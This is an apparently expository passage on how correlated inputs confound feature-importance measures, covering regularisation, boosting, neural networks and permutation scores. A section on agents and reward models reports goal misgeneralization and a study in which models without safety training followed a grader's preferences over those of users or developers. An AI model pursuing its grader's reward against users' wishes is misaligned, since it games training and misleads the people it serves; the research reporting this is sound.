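Haufe and Meinecke's group propose a correction for linear models that scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. As they intend, this removes credit from suppressors, so the second channel in the heartbeat example gets 0. But it also restores credit to stand-ins. In the running example, X2 gets 0.9 because it varies with the output, even though the model does not use it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the correction to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation around each case.

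Scoring each input alone also avoids suppressors, but it fails when inputs matter only in combination, as with the two coin tosses described earlier. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that telling a suppressor from a cause takes knowledge of how the data arose. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4·carbohydrate + 40·diabetes + noise

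In this example, diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, 15 per cent of patients have it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a patient's glucose reading is 129. If the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, the reading lies midway between the values expected with and without diabetes, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15 per cent. If the patient ate 110 grams, breakfast fully accounts for the reading, and the probability falls below 0.01 per cent. An importance score will therefore show carbohydrate as lowering the risk of diabetes. We can reject the conclusion that a large breakfast protects against the disease only because we already know how breakfast, glucose and diabetes are related. Martin and Haufe's remedy, a causal variant of SHAP, takes that knowledge as input, in the form of a causal diagram.

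### What breaks the tie

An experimenter can distinguish most of the mechanisms in this section's first table by setting X1 at random. If X1 affects both Y and X2, both respond. If X2 affects X1, Y responds but X2 does not. If Y causes X1 or the two share a hidden cause, Y does not respond. Randomisation stops X1 from depending on whatever normally determines it, so any remaining association must come from X1's effect.

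An experiment can still mislead if it changes the wrong variable. In the proxy example, changing either reading without changing T would have no effect on Y. An experimenter who did this could wrongly dismiss X2, even though X2 is meant to measure T, the true driver.

Setting inputs independently also helps with the problem of precision from the previous section. Any prediction from two inputs can be rewritten in terms of their sum and difference:

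b1·x1 + b2·x2 = ½(b1 + b2)(x1 + x2) + ½(b1 − b2)(x1 − x2)

The only part that depends on b1 − b2 is multiplied by x1 − x2, so a case in which the inputs are equal reveals nothing about the difference between the coefficients. The information in a case, meaning its contribution to the precision of the estimate, is (x1 − x2)²/(4σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. For standardised inputs the average of (x1 − x2)² is 2(1 − ρ), which gives

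average information per case = (1 − ρ) / (2σ²)

This is 0.005/σ² at a correlation of 0.99 and 0.5/σ² for independently set inputs. One case with independently set inputs is therefore worth 100 ordinary cases at a correlation of 0.99, and 10 at a correlation of 0.9.

A small experiment can thus improve the estimate of the difference between the coefficients more than a large increase in the sample. In the previous section, 100 ordinary cases at a correlation of 0.99 gave the difference a standard error of 1.41. Adding ten cases with independently set inputs cuts it to 0.43, whereas ten more ordinary cases would cut it only to 1.35. Setting the inputs to opposite values, one high and the other low, doubles the information each added case gives about the difference. Such cases give no information about the sum of the coefficients, but the ordinary cases already determine that well.

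This calculation assumes that the same equation holds in the experimental and the ordinary cases. If X1 is only a symptom of Y, changing X1 in the experiment will not change Y, and pooling the cases would average two different relations. The analyst should first fit the experimental cases separately and check that the coefficients agree.

Correlated inputs sometimes diverge without an experiment. At a correlation of 0.99, a case in which X1 and X2 differ by 2 provides 200 times as much information about the difference between their effects as the average case. But an analyst needs to know why the inputs diverged. In the Lending Club data, loan amount and instalment diverge because of the term and the interest rate, either of which may itself affect default. Natural exceptions are as good as an experiment only if whatever separated the inputs has no other connection with the target.

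Other outside knowledge can rule out mechanisms. For example, a measurement taken before the outcome cannot be a symptom of it, although the two may still share a hidden cause.

### Bounding importance when inputs are missing

If no experiment is possible, an analyst can at least ask how strong a hidden variable would have to be to overturn a result. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this, called UNIVERSE, which aims to bound the importance an input would have in the best possible model if all relevant variables, including unrecorded ones, were available.

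Their idea is to split that ideal model into parts. For each value of the hidden variable, the ideal model reduces to a sub-model that uses only the recorded inputs. If income is hidden, for example, there is one sub-model for people with high incomes and another for people with low incomes. The analyst doesn't know these sub-models, but makes three assumptions about them:

- The class of models under study, such as small decision trees, contains every sub-model.
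- When applied to the whole dataset, no sub-model has an error above a limit ε that the analyst chooses. A low limit expresses the belief that the recorded inputs already contain most of the important information.
- An input's importance to a sub-model differs by at most τ between the cases that the sub-model describes and the remaining cases.

By the second assumption, all the sub-models belong to the Rashomon set of models with error up to ε. The method raises this limit to allow for sampling error and any penalty on complex models, then computes the set. It finds the lowest and highest importance of the input across the set, and widens this range to allow for error in estimating importance and for the drift τ.

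Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, which covered criminal reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine. They split each dataset in half and generated the outcomes in each half with a different decision tree, so the hidden variable was which half a case belonged to. They aimed for bounds that would contain the true importance at least 80 per cent of the time, and achieved this on all four datasets. Leaving out the adjustments could make the bounds far too narrow. However, these tests used the true values of ε and τ, which a real analyst has to guess.

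Donnelly and colleagues also applied UNIVERSE to credit data from the company FICO, where the strongest predictor is a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best small decision tree had an error rate of 29 per cent, and the score mattered to every nearly optimal tree. But if ε is 32 per cent, the bounds include zero even when τ is 0. They conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace the score. The result supports the weaker claim that a hidden variable of moderate strength could make the score unnecessary, but nothing in the data shows that such a variable exists. The bounds also concern predictive importance, so even a lower bound well above zero would not establish that changing an input changes the outcome.

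### The same ambiguity in trained agents and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does, and correlated features of its environment can leave the intended goal ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end were rewarded equally. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end.

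Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking the colour and seeking the shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the learning method.

Even two parts of the same agent resolved the ambiguity differently. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the agent ran through it, away from the position with the highest estimate, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

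Breaking the correlation in a few training levels largely solved the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, the agent was much more likely to collect it in the test. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The number of levels where the two goals must differ for an agent to learn the right one varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze games. With standard training, the goals had to differ in about 10 per cent of levels in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. They also prove why a small share of these levels may not be enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the goals differ in a share α of levels, an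 agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α in reward on average. When α is below the tolerance of the training process, that agent counts as good enough, just as a model with its weight on the idle input can stay in the Rashomon set. Training that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward usually needed fewer levels where the goals differ, but it did worse than standard training in one game when its estimates of the shortfall were poor.

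The ambiguity also arises when the reward is learned from human choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot arm choosing between two cubes. The preferred cube was always the larger one and, within each task, always the same colour. On the picking task, a reward model trained on these choices ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly, but only 54 per cent when the colours were swapped. A version that worked from images fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so it was mostly following colour.

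Adding a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", supplied the missing causal knowledge. Models trained on two tasks together picked correctly after the colour swap 60 per cent of the time without reasons and 82 per cent with them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy with reasons to 91 per cent, but improved the baseline models little.

A similar problem arises in reward models for language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes that response length and style can raise a learned reward without making an answer better. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a case in which people who ask certain kinds of question also tend to want certain kinds of answer, so a reward model may mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

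A language model that does what its users want and one that does what its grader rewards can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore uses an experiment to tell them apart. The researchers train copies of a model on artificial documents that describe the grader and the users or developers as having different preferences, then compare how the copies behave. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training often followed the grader.

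## Which of several correlated inputs does a trained model rely on?

If many models predict almost equally well, the training method determines which of them the analyst gets. Some methods spread weight over correlated inputs, and others concentrate it on one. Two analysts with the same data can therefore report different inputs as important because they used different methods.

In linear regression, the most common way to settle the choice is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. The regression methods below all minimise

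½ · (mean squared error) + penalty

A number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Analysts usually choose it by testing predictions on cases left out of the fitting. The worked examples use λ = 0.1 and assume unlimited data unless they give a sample size.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients. With two inputs, the penalty is ½λ(b1² + b2²). Suppose that X2 is an exact copy of X1. The predictions then depend only on the sum s = b1 + b2, while the penalty depends on

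b1² + b2² = ½s² + ½(b1 − b2)²

For a given sum, the ridge penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, so any positive λ splits the weight equally between the two copies. With λ = 0.1, each copy gets 0.476 rather than 0.5, because the penalty also shrinks the sum slightly below 1. With ten copies, each gets about 0.1, so an important quantity can look unimportant because it appears many times in the data.

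Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that every strictly convex penalty splits the coefficient equally between identical copies of an input. A penalty is strictly convex if its value at the average of any two different sets of coefficients is less than the average of its values at the two sets. The copies must have the same scale. If X2 is X1 multiplied by 2, ridge makes b2 twice as large as b1, and X2 then supplies 80 per cent of the prediction. Standardising the inputs removes this effect.

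For near-copies, ridge shrinks the sum and the difference of the coefficients by different amounts. Both equal 1 in the running example without a penalty. With the penalty they become

b1 + b2 = (1 + ρ) / (1 + ρ + λ)
b1 − b2 = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + λ)

At a correlation of 0.9, the penalty reduces the sum of the coefficients only to 0.95, but it reduces their difference to 0.5. The coefficients are therefore 0.725 for X1 and 0.225 for X2, so X2 gains weight even though it is the idle input. At a correlation of 0.99, they are 0.52 and 0.43. The penalty acts mainly on the difference, which the data determine poorly.

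Ridge also makes the coefficients much steadier from sample to sample. With 100 cases at a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference between them falls from 1.41 to about 0.13, but the estimates of the difference cluster around 0.09 instead of the true 1. Ridge does not improve the ranking of the two inputs, because it multiplies the estimated difference by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged. The idle input still has the larger coefficient in about 24 per cent of samples.

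### The lasso

The lasso penalises absolute values, λ(|b1| + |b2|), and can set coefficients to exactly zero. When the two inputs are exact copies, it doesn't determine how the weight is split between them. The coefficients (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) make the same predictions and have the same penalty, as does every other split of 0.9 into two non-negative parts. A split with opposite signs, such as (1.9, −1), has a larger penalty because its absolute values add up to 2.9.

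The result then depends on the fitting algorithm. One common algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and adjusts them one at a time. It gives the whole 0.9 to whichever copy comes first in the data file. The second copy then can't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty on a nonzero coefficient.

Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that such ties essentially never occur if the inputs come from a continuous joint distribution, even when there are more inputs than cases. They can occur with discrete inputs or with columns computed from other columns. In an example with five cases and ten inputs, two algorithms gave the fourth input coefficients of 0.497 and 0, so whether an analyst called it important could depend on the algorithm. Tibshirani also proves that tied solutions always make the same predictions and never give an input opposite signs, whereas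 least squares solutions can give an input opposite signs when there are more inputs than cases.

With near-copies the solution is unique. Suppose that both least-squares coefficients are positive and that the lasso keeps both inputs, changing the coefficients by u and v. At the minimum, the slope of the error must balance the slope of the penalty for each input:

u + ρv = −λ
ρu + v = −λ

Hence u = v = −λ/(1 + ρ). The lasso subtracts the same amount from each coefficient and drops an input whose coefficient would otherwise fall below zero. In the running example the least-squares coefficients are 1 and 0, so the lasso drops X2 and gives X1 a coefficient of 0.9. It keeps the right input, but the coefficient is a little too small.

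The same formula contradicts a claim in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that the lasso penalty "selects exactly one feature from each correlated group" at any correlation above zero. If the two inputs have equal true coefficients b, the lasso keeps both, at

b − λ/(1 + ρ)

With b = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, each coefficient is 0.447. A penalty strong enough to remove one input removes both. The claim is closer to the truth in small samples, where chance makes one least-squares coefficient much larger than the other. With 100 cases, a correlation of 0.99 and noise of variance 1, the lasso keeps both equally important inputs in only about half of samples.

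Chance also affects which input survives. The next table applies the formula to the running example with 100 cases, assuming the sample variances and correlation equal their true values. Its entries are percentages of samples.

| Correlation | Lasso keeps only X1 | Keeps both | Keeps only X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59 | 41 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 51 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.9999 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

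Zou and Hastie write that the lasso tends to select only one of a group of very highly correlated inputs and "does not care which one is selected". In this example, that description fits at a correlation of 0.9999, where the selection is almost a coin toss, but not at 0.9.

### When does the lasso find the right inputs?

More data would correct the selection in the running example, but not in every case. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give a condition that separates the two situations. Call an input relevant if its true coefficient is not zero. Let C11 contain the correlations among the relevant inputs, C21 the correlations between the irrelevant inputs and the relevant ones, and β1 the true coefficients of the relevant inputs. The irrepresentable condition is

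|C21 · C11⁻¹ · sign(β1)| < 1

for every irrelevant input. In words, regress the irrelevant input on the relevant ones, reverse the sign of each resulting coefficient whose relevant input has a negative effect on the target, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1, so that the relevant inputs cannot fully "represent" the irrelevant one.

Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of inputs, if the total is below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso with a suitable penalty finds the relevant inputs and their signs with probability approaching 1 as the amount of data grows. If the condition fails, no choice of penalty achieves this.

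The running example satisfies the condition at any correlation below 1, since the total is just ρ. A correlation of 0.6 can be more harmful when there are two relevant inputs. Take two independent inputs X1 and X2, let the target be X1 + X2 + noise, and let an idle third input be

X3 = 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X2 + noise

The total is 1.2, so the condition fails. The idle input X3 has a covariance of 1.2 with the target, against 1 for each relevant input, so a strong penalty leaves only X3 in the model. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the lasso gives X1 and X2 coefficients of 0.86 each and X3 a coefficient of 0.07. A weaker penalty brings X3's coefficient closer to zero but never makes it exactly zero. If the target were X1 − X2 + noise, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would correctly drop X3.

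An analyst cannot check the condition from the correlations among inputs alone, because it also depends on which inputs are relevant and on the signs of their effects, which the lasso is supposed to identify.

### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to drop useless inputs, as the lasso does, but to keep groups of correlated ones together. It uses both penalties. In their notation it minimises

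‖y − Xb‖² + λ2·Σb² + λ1·Σ|b|

where ‖·‖ is the square root of a sum of squares, y lists the centred target values and X contains the inputs, each centred and scaled so that its squares sum to 1. They prove that if two inputs with correlation ρ have non-zero coefficients of the same sign, then

|b_i − b_j| ≤ (‖y‖ / λ2) · √(2(1 − ρ))

The theorem as printed divides by the sum of the absolute target values, but the proof supports the version with ‖y‖.

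The proof shows why the inputs group together. At the minimum, a small change in either coefficient must leave the total unchanged. This gives one equation for each input, and when we subtract one equation from the other, the lasso terms cancel because the signs agree. What remains is

b_i − b_j = (x_i − x_j)·r / λ2

where r lists the model's errors on the individual cases. If two columns are nearly the same, x_i − x_j is short. Its length is √(2(1 − ρ)), or 0.14 at a correlation of 0.99. The errors can't be longer than ‖y‖ either, since the model could always have predicted zero. The gap between the coefficients must therefore be small unless λ2 is small too. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, shows that the same bound holds when the coefficients have different signs.

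The table compares the methods on the running example. The elastic net row uses the penalty ½λ2·Σb² + λ1·Σ|b| with λ1 = λ2 = 0.1, and omits the final rescaling that Zou and Hastie apply equally to all coefficients.

| Method | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | any split of 1 |
| Ridge | 0.725, 0.225 | 0.52, 0.43 | 0.476, 0.476 |
| Lasso | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 | any same-sign split of 0.9 |
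| Elastic net | 0.675, 0.175 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.43, 0.43 |

Grouping is a drawback here because X2 doesn't affect the target, but it helps when the members of a group share a cause. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, 15 of 40 inputs affected the target, in three groups of five near-copies. An ideal method would have kept those 15. The lasso kept a median of 11 inputs and the elastic net 16, and the elastic net's median prediction error was about a quarter lower than the lasso's. The elastic net doesn't require the analyst to specify the groups in advance, unlike the group lasso, which keeps or drops each specified group as a whole.

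### Boosted trees and random forests

A decision tree predicts by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. At each split, the training algorithm picks the input and threshold that most improve the fit. Two nearly identical inputs improve it almost equally, so a tiny accidental difference determines which one the algorithm picks. In a model with many trees, how much the model relies on each input also depends on how the method combines the trees.

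Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose that an early choice between correlated inputs reinforces itself. If the first tree splits on input A, it removes part of the signal that A shares with its near-copy B. Both inputs are then less useful, but A has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, and this advantage accumulates over many trees.

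One experiment used a group of five equally important inputs with correlations of 0.9. The top input's share of the group's importance grew steadily as trees were added to a single model, but stayed flat when the same total number of trees was spread across independently trained models that were then averaged. A common setting that gives each tree only a random subset of the columns weakens the effect, because the favored input is sometimes unavailable, but does not eliminate it.

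Caraker and colleagues turn this mechanism into a formula. They assume that the first-chosen input gets a share 1/(2 − ρ²) of the splits and its rival (1 − ρ²)/(2 − ρ²), because only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the rival's variance is left once the first input is known. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first input is more important than its rival by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For two inputs, this is the same expression as the variance inflation factor. Caraker and colleagues verified the derivation by computer, but the split shares are assumed, not derived. To test this assumption, they trained models with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, on 2,000 cases with ten inputs in two groups of five. Each model had 100 trees, and they repeated the training with 30 random seeds. The table gives the ratio of split counts within a group.

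| Tree depth | Correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single split) | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

The formula predicts a ratio of 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9, but the measured ratio was 1.99 for single-split trees and 1.30 for trees of depth 3. At a correlation of 0.95, the prediction is about four to eight times too high. For trees of depth 10, most of the imbalance is already present at a correlation of 0.3, so correlation cannot be its main cause.

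Caraker and colleagues explain part of the gap. A single split turns a bell-shaped input into two values, which retain only 2/π, or 64 per cent, of its variance. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² in the formula gives about 2.07 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measurement for single-split trees. Trees of depth 3 each use several inputs, so the splits are spread across the group. The experiment also used groups of five inputs and applied every tree's correction at full size, whereas the derivation assumes two inputs and small corrections.

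The formula is also doubtful for a more basic reason. Suppose that the target is ½X1 + ½X2 + noise, that X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and that a boosting method adds small linear terms instead of trees. Both inputs start with a covariance of 0.95 with the target. After the method subtracts a small amount a·X1, the remaining covariances are 0.95 − a for X1 and 0.95 − 0.9a for X2. The method therefore picks X2 next, and continues to alternate between the two. So sequential fitting does not by itself favour the input chosen first. The concentration that Caraker and colleagues measured must come from something this linear calculation omits, such as the way trees use thresholds.

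A random forest trains its trees independently, each on a random resample of the cases, so errors in one tree don't carry over to another. If the first split in each of 400 trees used one of two equally useful inputs, picked by a coin toss, each input would get about 200 first splits, give or take 10. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the importance ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. But the resamples all come from the same dataset, so if one input happens to fit that dataset slightly better, most trees may split on it first, and adding trees will not correct this.

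Random forests usually limit each split to a random subset of the inputs, which makes them use correlated inputs more evenly. In the running example, a forest limited to one of the two inputs at random for each split makes its first split on the idle input in half of its trees. Janssen and colleagues write that, with duplicate inputs, a random forest may use both equally often and divide the importance between them, while the lasso may give all of it to one.

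### Neural networks

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Even without a penalty, this affects how weight is divided between correlated inputs. In a linear model with two identical inputs, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights must sum to 1 to fit the data best, training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training that starts at (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1).

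When inputs are near-copies, gradient descent eventually reaches the least-squares answer, but it can take a long time. At a correlation of 0.99, the sum of the weights approaches its final value 199 times as fast as the difference between them does. In the running example, when the sum is within 0.3 per cent of its final value, training from (0, 0) has reached weights of only about 0.51 and 0.48. Stopping at that point has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty.

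In larger networks, the correlated inputs are often whole patterns, such as an object's shape and colour, and one may be much easier to learn than another. In 2020 Hermann and Lampinen studied which features image-recognition networks learn first. According to Paren (2026) in *Sometimes less is more*, they suggested that the simple features are those that a linear model can most easily decode from an untrained network.

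An experiment by Shah and others in the same year showed how strong the preference for simple features can be. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it. Every image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. Shah's group trained a variety of networks, and all relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation and combining several networks did not reduce this reliance.

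The newer work qualifies that result. It ranks a network's components by how much they matter, treats the top-ranked ones as the most important features, and in this way finds networks that do use the photograph. Neural networks therefore do not inevitably ignore the photograph on this task.

If one cue is simpler but another predicts better, the amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as data compression. A model that uses a given cue has a fixed cost L, the number of bits needed to describe the model, and an extra cost D for each case that it predicts imperfectly on average. With N cases, the total is

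L + N·D

A network should switch from a simple cue to a complex one when the better predictions repay the longer description:

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

For instance, if the complex cue requires 900 extra bits and saves 0.3 bits per case, the model should switch to it at 3,000 cases. If two cues predict equally well, as the digit and the photograph do, the complex one saves nothing per case, and no amount of data will make the model switch.

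Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easy but less reliable cue. In other versions, a small watermark was a highly reliable cue, but using it required memorising many arbitrary patterns. They measured a network's reliance on each cue by the cue's permutation importance.

With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. In the watermark version, they relied on shape most at an intermediate amount of data, then switched to the watermark as the data increased. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, because each of its candidate models uses only one cue, but the networks switched gradually. The theory also measures a cue's simplicity by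 how few cases a network needs to learn it, so it can predict when the preference changes but does not explain what makes one cue easier than another.

Paren varied ease of learning and reliability separately. Each cue was a string of bits, and its value depended on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the string was odd or even. Longer strings are harder to learn. Some datasets contained five short cues that were each right 60 per cent of the time, and one cue that was always right. With 8,000 training cases, both a standard network and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, generally failed to use the perfect cue once it had ten or more bits. Both still fitted the training cases almost perfectly, so the failure could not be detected from their training accuracy.

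Training on fresh examples at every step improved the standard network but often made the transformer worse. In simpler datasets with one 8-bit cue that was right 85 per cent of the time and a second cue of 6 to 12 bits, both types of network learned to use the better cue once they had at least 80,000 examples. In the single-cue experiments, transformers coped better with unreliable cues, while standard networks coped better with complicated ones. Paren cautions against treating this as a direct comparison, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

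### When is the added preference justified?

Regularisation makes the answer unique or more stable by adding a preference that does not come from the data. Zou and Hastie note that, in Bayesian terms, ridge corresponds to a prior belief that the coefficients are normally distributed around zero. The lasso corresponds to a prior with a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, which suits problems where a few inputs matter a lot and most matter little.

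A model's preference for relying on a few inputs or spreading weight across many improves predictions when it matches how many inputs affect the target. Two of Zou and Hastie's simulations used eight inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and 20 training cases. When only three inputs affected the target, the lasso had a median error of 3.06 and ridge had 4.49. When all eight had equal effects, the lasso had 3.87 and ridge had 2.84.

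For prediction, an analyst can therefore choose the method by its performance on new cases. That test is much less useful for deciding how to divide weight between near-copies. In the running example at a correlation of 0.99, ridge gives the idle input nearly half of the weight but raises the mean squared error by only 0.6 per cent.

An analyst needs a reason from outside the data to interpret how a model splits weight between correlated inputs. If two thermometers of the same make measure the same room, equal weights are sensible because their errors should be equally large. If each measurement costs money, it is reasonable to prefer few inputs, even when the choice among them is arbitrary, because any good stand-in will do. Neither reason applies to someone who wants to know which of two correlated genes affects a disease. Ridge would tend to credit both and the lasso might credit only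 one, but either result would partly reflect the penalty.

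## What happens to an input's score when it is shuffled or removed?

An analyst can measure how much an input matters by removing its information and checking how much worse the predictions become. The result depends on how the analyst removes it. Permutation importance replaces the input's values with values from other, randomly chosen cases. Conditional importance replaces them with values that are plausible given the other inputs. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) retrains the model without the input.

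### How the three scores work

Permutation importance needs only a trained model and some cases, preferably new ones:

1. Measure the model's error.
2. Shuffle one input's values among the cases and leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the error again and subtract the original error.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

Conditional importance changes only step 2. The analyst replaces each value with a random draw from the values the input tends to take given the other inputs in that case. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, do this by predicting the input from the other inputs, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases and adding them back to the predictions. An analyst can also condition on only some of the other inputs, which is called relative feature importance in *xplainfi*.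 Conditioning on none of them gives permutation importance.

For LOCO, the analyst deletes the column, trains a new model on the remaining columns with the same method, and subtracts the old model's error from the new model's.

In one case from the running example, X1 is 2 and X2 is 1.8. Shuffling replaces X1 with a value drawn from the whole population, and about two-thirds of the time that value lies between −1 and 1. Conditional importance replaces X1 with 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under LOCO, the new model uses only X2 and predicts 1.62.

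### Scores for a correct linear model

Suppose a linear model has the correct coefficients and standardised inputs. Replacing an input X, which has coefficient b, with X' changes the prediction by b(X' − X). The model's original errors are noise unrelated to this change, so the mean squared error rises by b² times the average of (X' − X)².

- With shuffling, X and X' are independent and each has variance 1, so the average is 2.
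- With conditional replacement, X and X' share the part that the other input predicts, which cancels. Each has its own residual of variance 1 − ρ², so the average is 2(1 − ρ²).
- With LOCO, the new model in effect replaces X with its best prediction from the other input. Only the residual of X remains, so the average is 1 − ρ².

| Measure | Correct linear model | X1, running example | X2, running example | Exact copies |
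|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2b² | 2 | 0 | depends on the coefficients |
| Conditional importance | 2b²(1 − ρ²) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 for both |
| LOCO | b²(1 − ρ²) | 0.19 | 0 | 0 for both |

When two inputs are exact copies, LOCO is zero for both, and conditional importance is also zero because the only plausible replacement for a value is the value already there. Permutation importance depends on how the training method divided the weight between the copies. The coefficients (1, 0) give scores of 2 and 0, (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5 for each input, and (3, −2) gives 18 and 8, although all three models make the same predictions on real cases.

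Trained models are rarely exactly correct, and when they aren't, permutation and conditional importance can differ even for an idle input. In the running example, the ridge model from the previous section has coefficients of 0.725 and 0.225. Its permutation importances are 1.16 for X1 and 0.11 for X2, both above zero because the model uses both inputs. But the conditional importance of X2 is 0. A conditional replacement for X2 has the same relation to X1 as the real X2, and neither adds information about the target beyond what X1 provides, so the average error stays the same. This holds for any model on new cases, so a conditional score of zero does not show that a model makes no use of an input.

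### Why shuffling misleads in flexible models

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates cases unlike any in the training data. A correct linear model still predicts well for them because its equation holds everywhere. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of training cases from a neighbouring region. Hooker and Mentch point out that those training cases may differ from the original case in both inputs. The prediction can then change a lot even if the shuffled input has no effect on the outcome.

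They measured the effect in the ten-input simulation mentioned earlier, with 2,000 cases and each input uniform between 0 and 1. The first five inputs had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version all inputs were independent, and in the other the first two had a correlation of 0.9. With independent inputs, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. With the correlated pair, permutation importance for forests and networks ranked both members above the three other inputs with the same coefficient, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly.

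In another version, both correlated inputs had a coefficient of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important. When the correlation was weak, larger samples eliminated the overrating of these inputs. When it was strong, the overrating shrank as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, but the average rank never fell below 5.

Extrapolation explains only part of this. Hooker and Mentch note that two correlated inputs with similar effects also produce a stronger joint signal, so a forest splits on them more often and fits their effects more fully.

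In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) offer a test that warns users when shuffling an input forces a random forest to extrapolate. After each shuffle, they measure the average distance between a case and the training cases in its leaves, the final groups into which the trees sort it. Shuffling even an independent input produces some distance, so they add an input of random numbers before training and check whether shuffling a real input produces longer distances than shuffling the random one.

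In a simulation with 500 cases and eight inputs, two inputs were correlated at 0.75 and the other six were independent. The correlated inputs had p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002, while the independent ones had median p-values above 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if shuffling the real input caused no more extrapolation than shuffling the artificial one. The test also detected dependence between two uncorrelated inputs, the sine and cosine of a random angle. It works poorly with many inputs because distances become similar in high dimensions, and its p-values rose steadily as the number of inputs grew from 10 to 250.

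The test detects extrapolation, but it does not measure how much extrapolation distorts a score. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the true value and count any amount by which the shuffled score exceeds it as inflation. Part of that difference would exist even without extrapolation. For example, in a correct linear model with a coefficient of 1 and a correlation of 0.75, the shuffled score is 2 and the conditional score is 0.875.

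### Should analysts resample conditionally instead?

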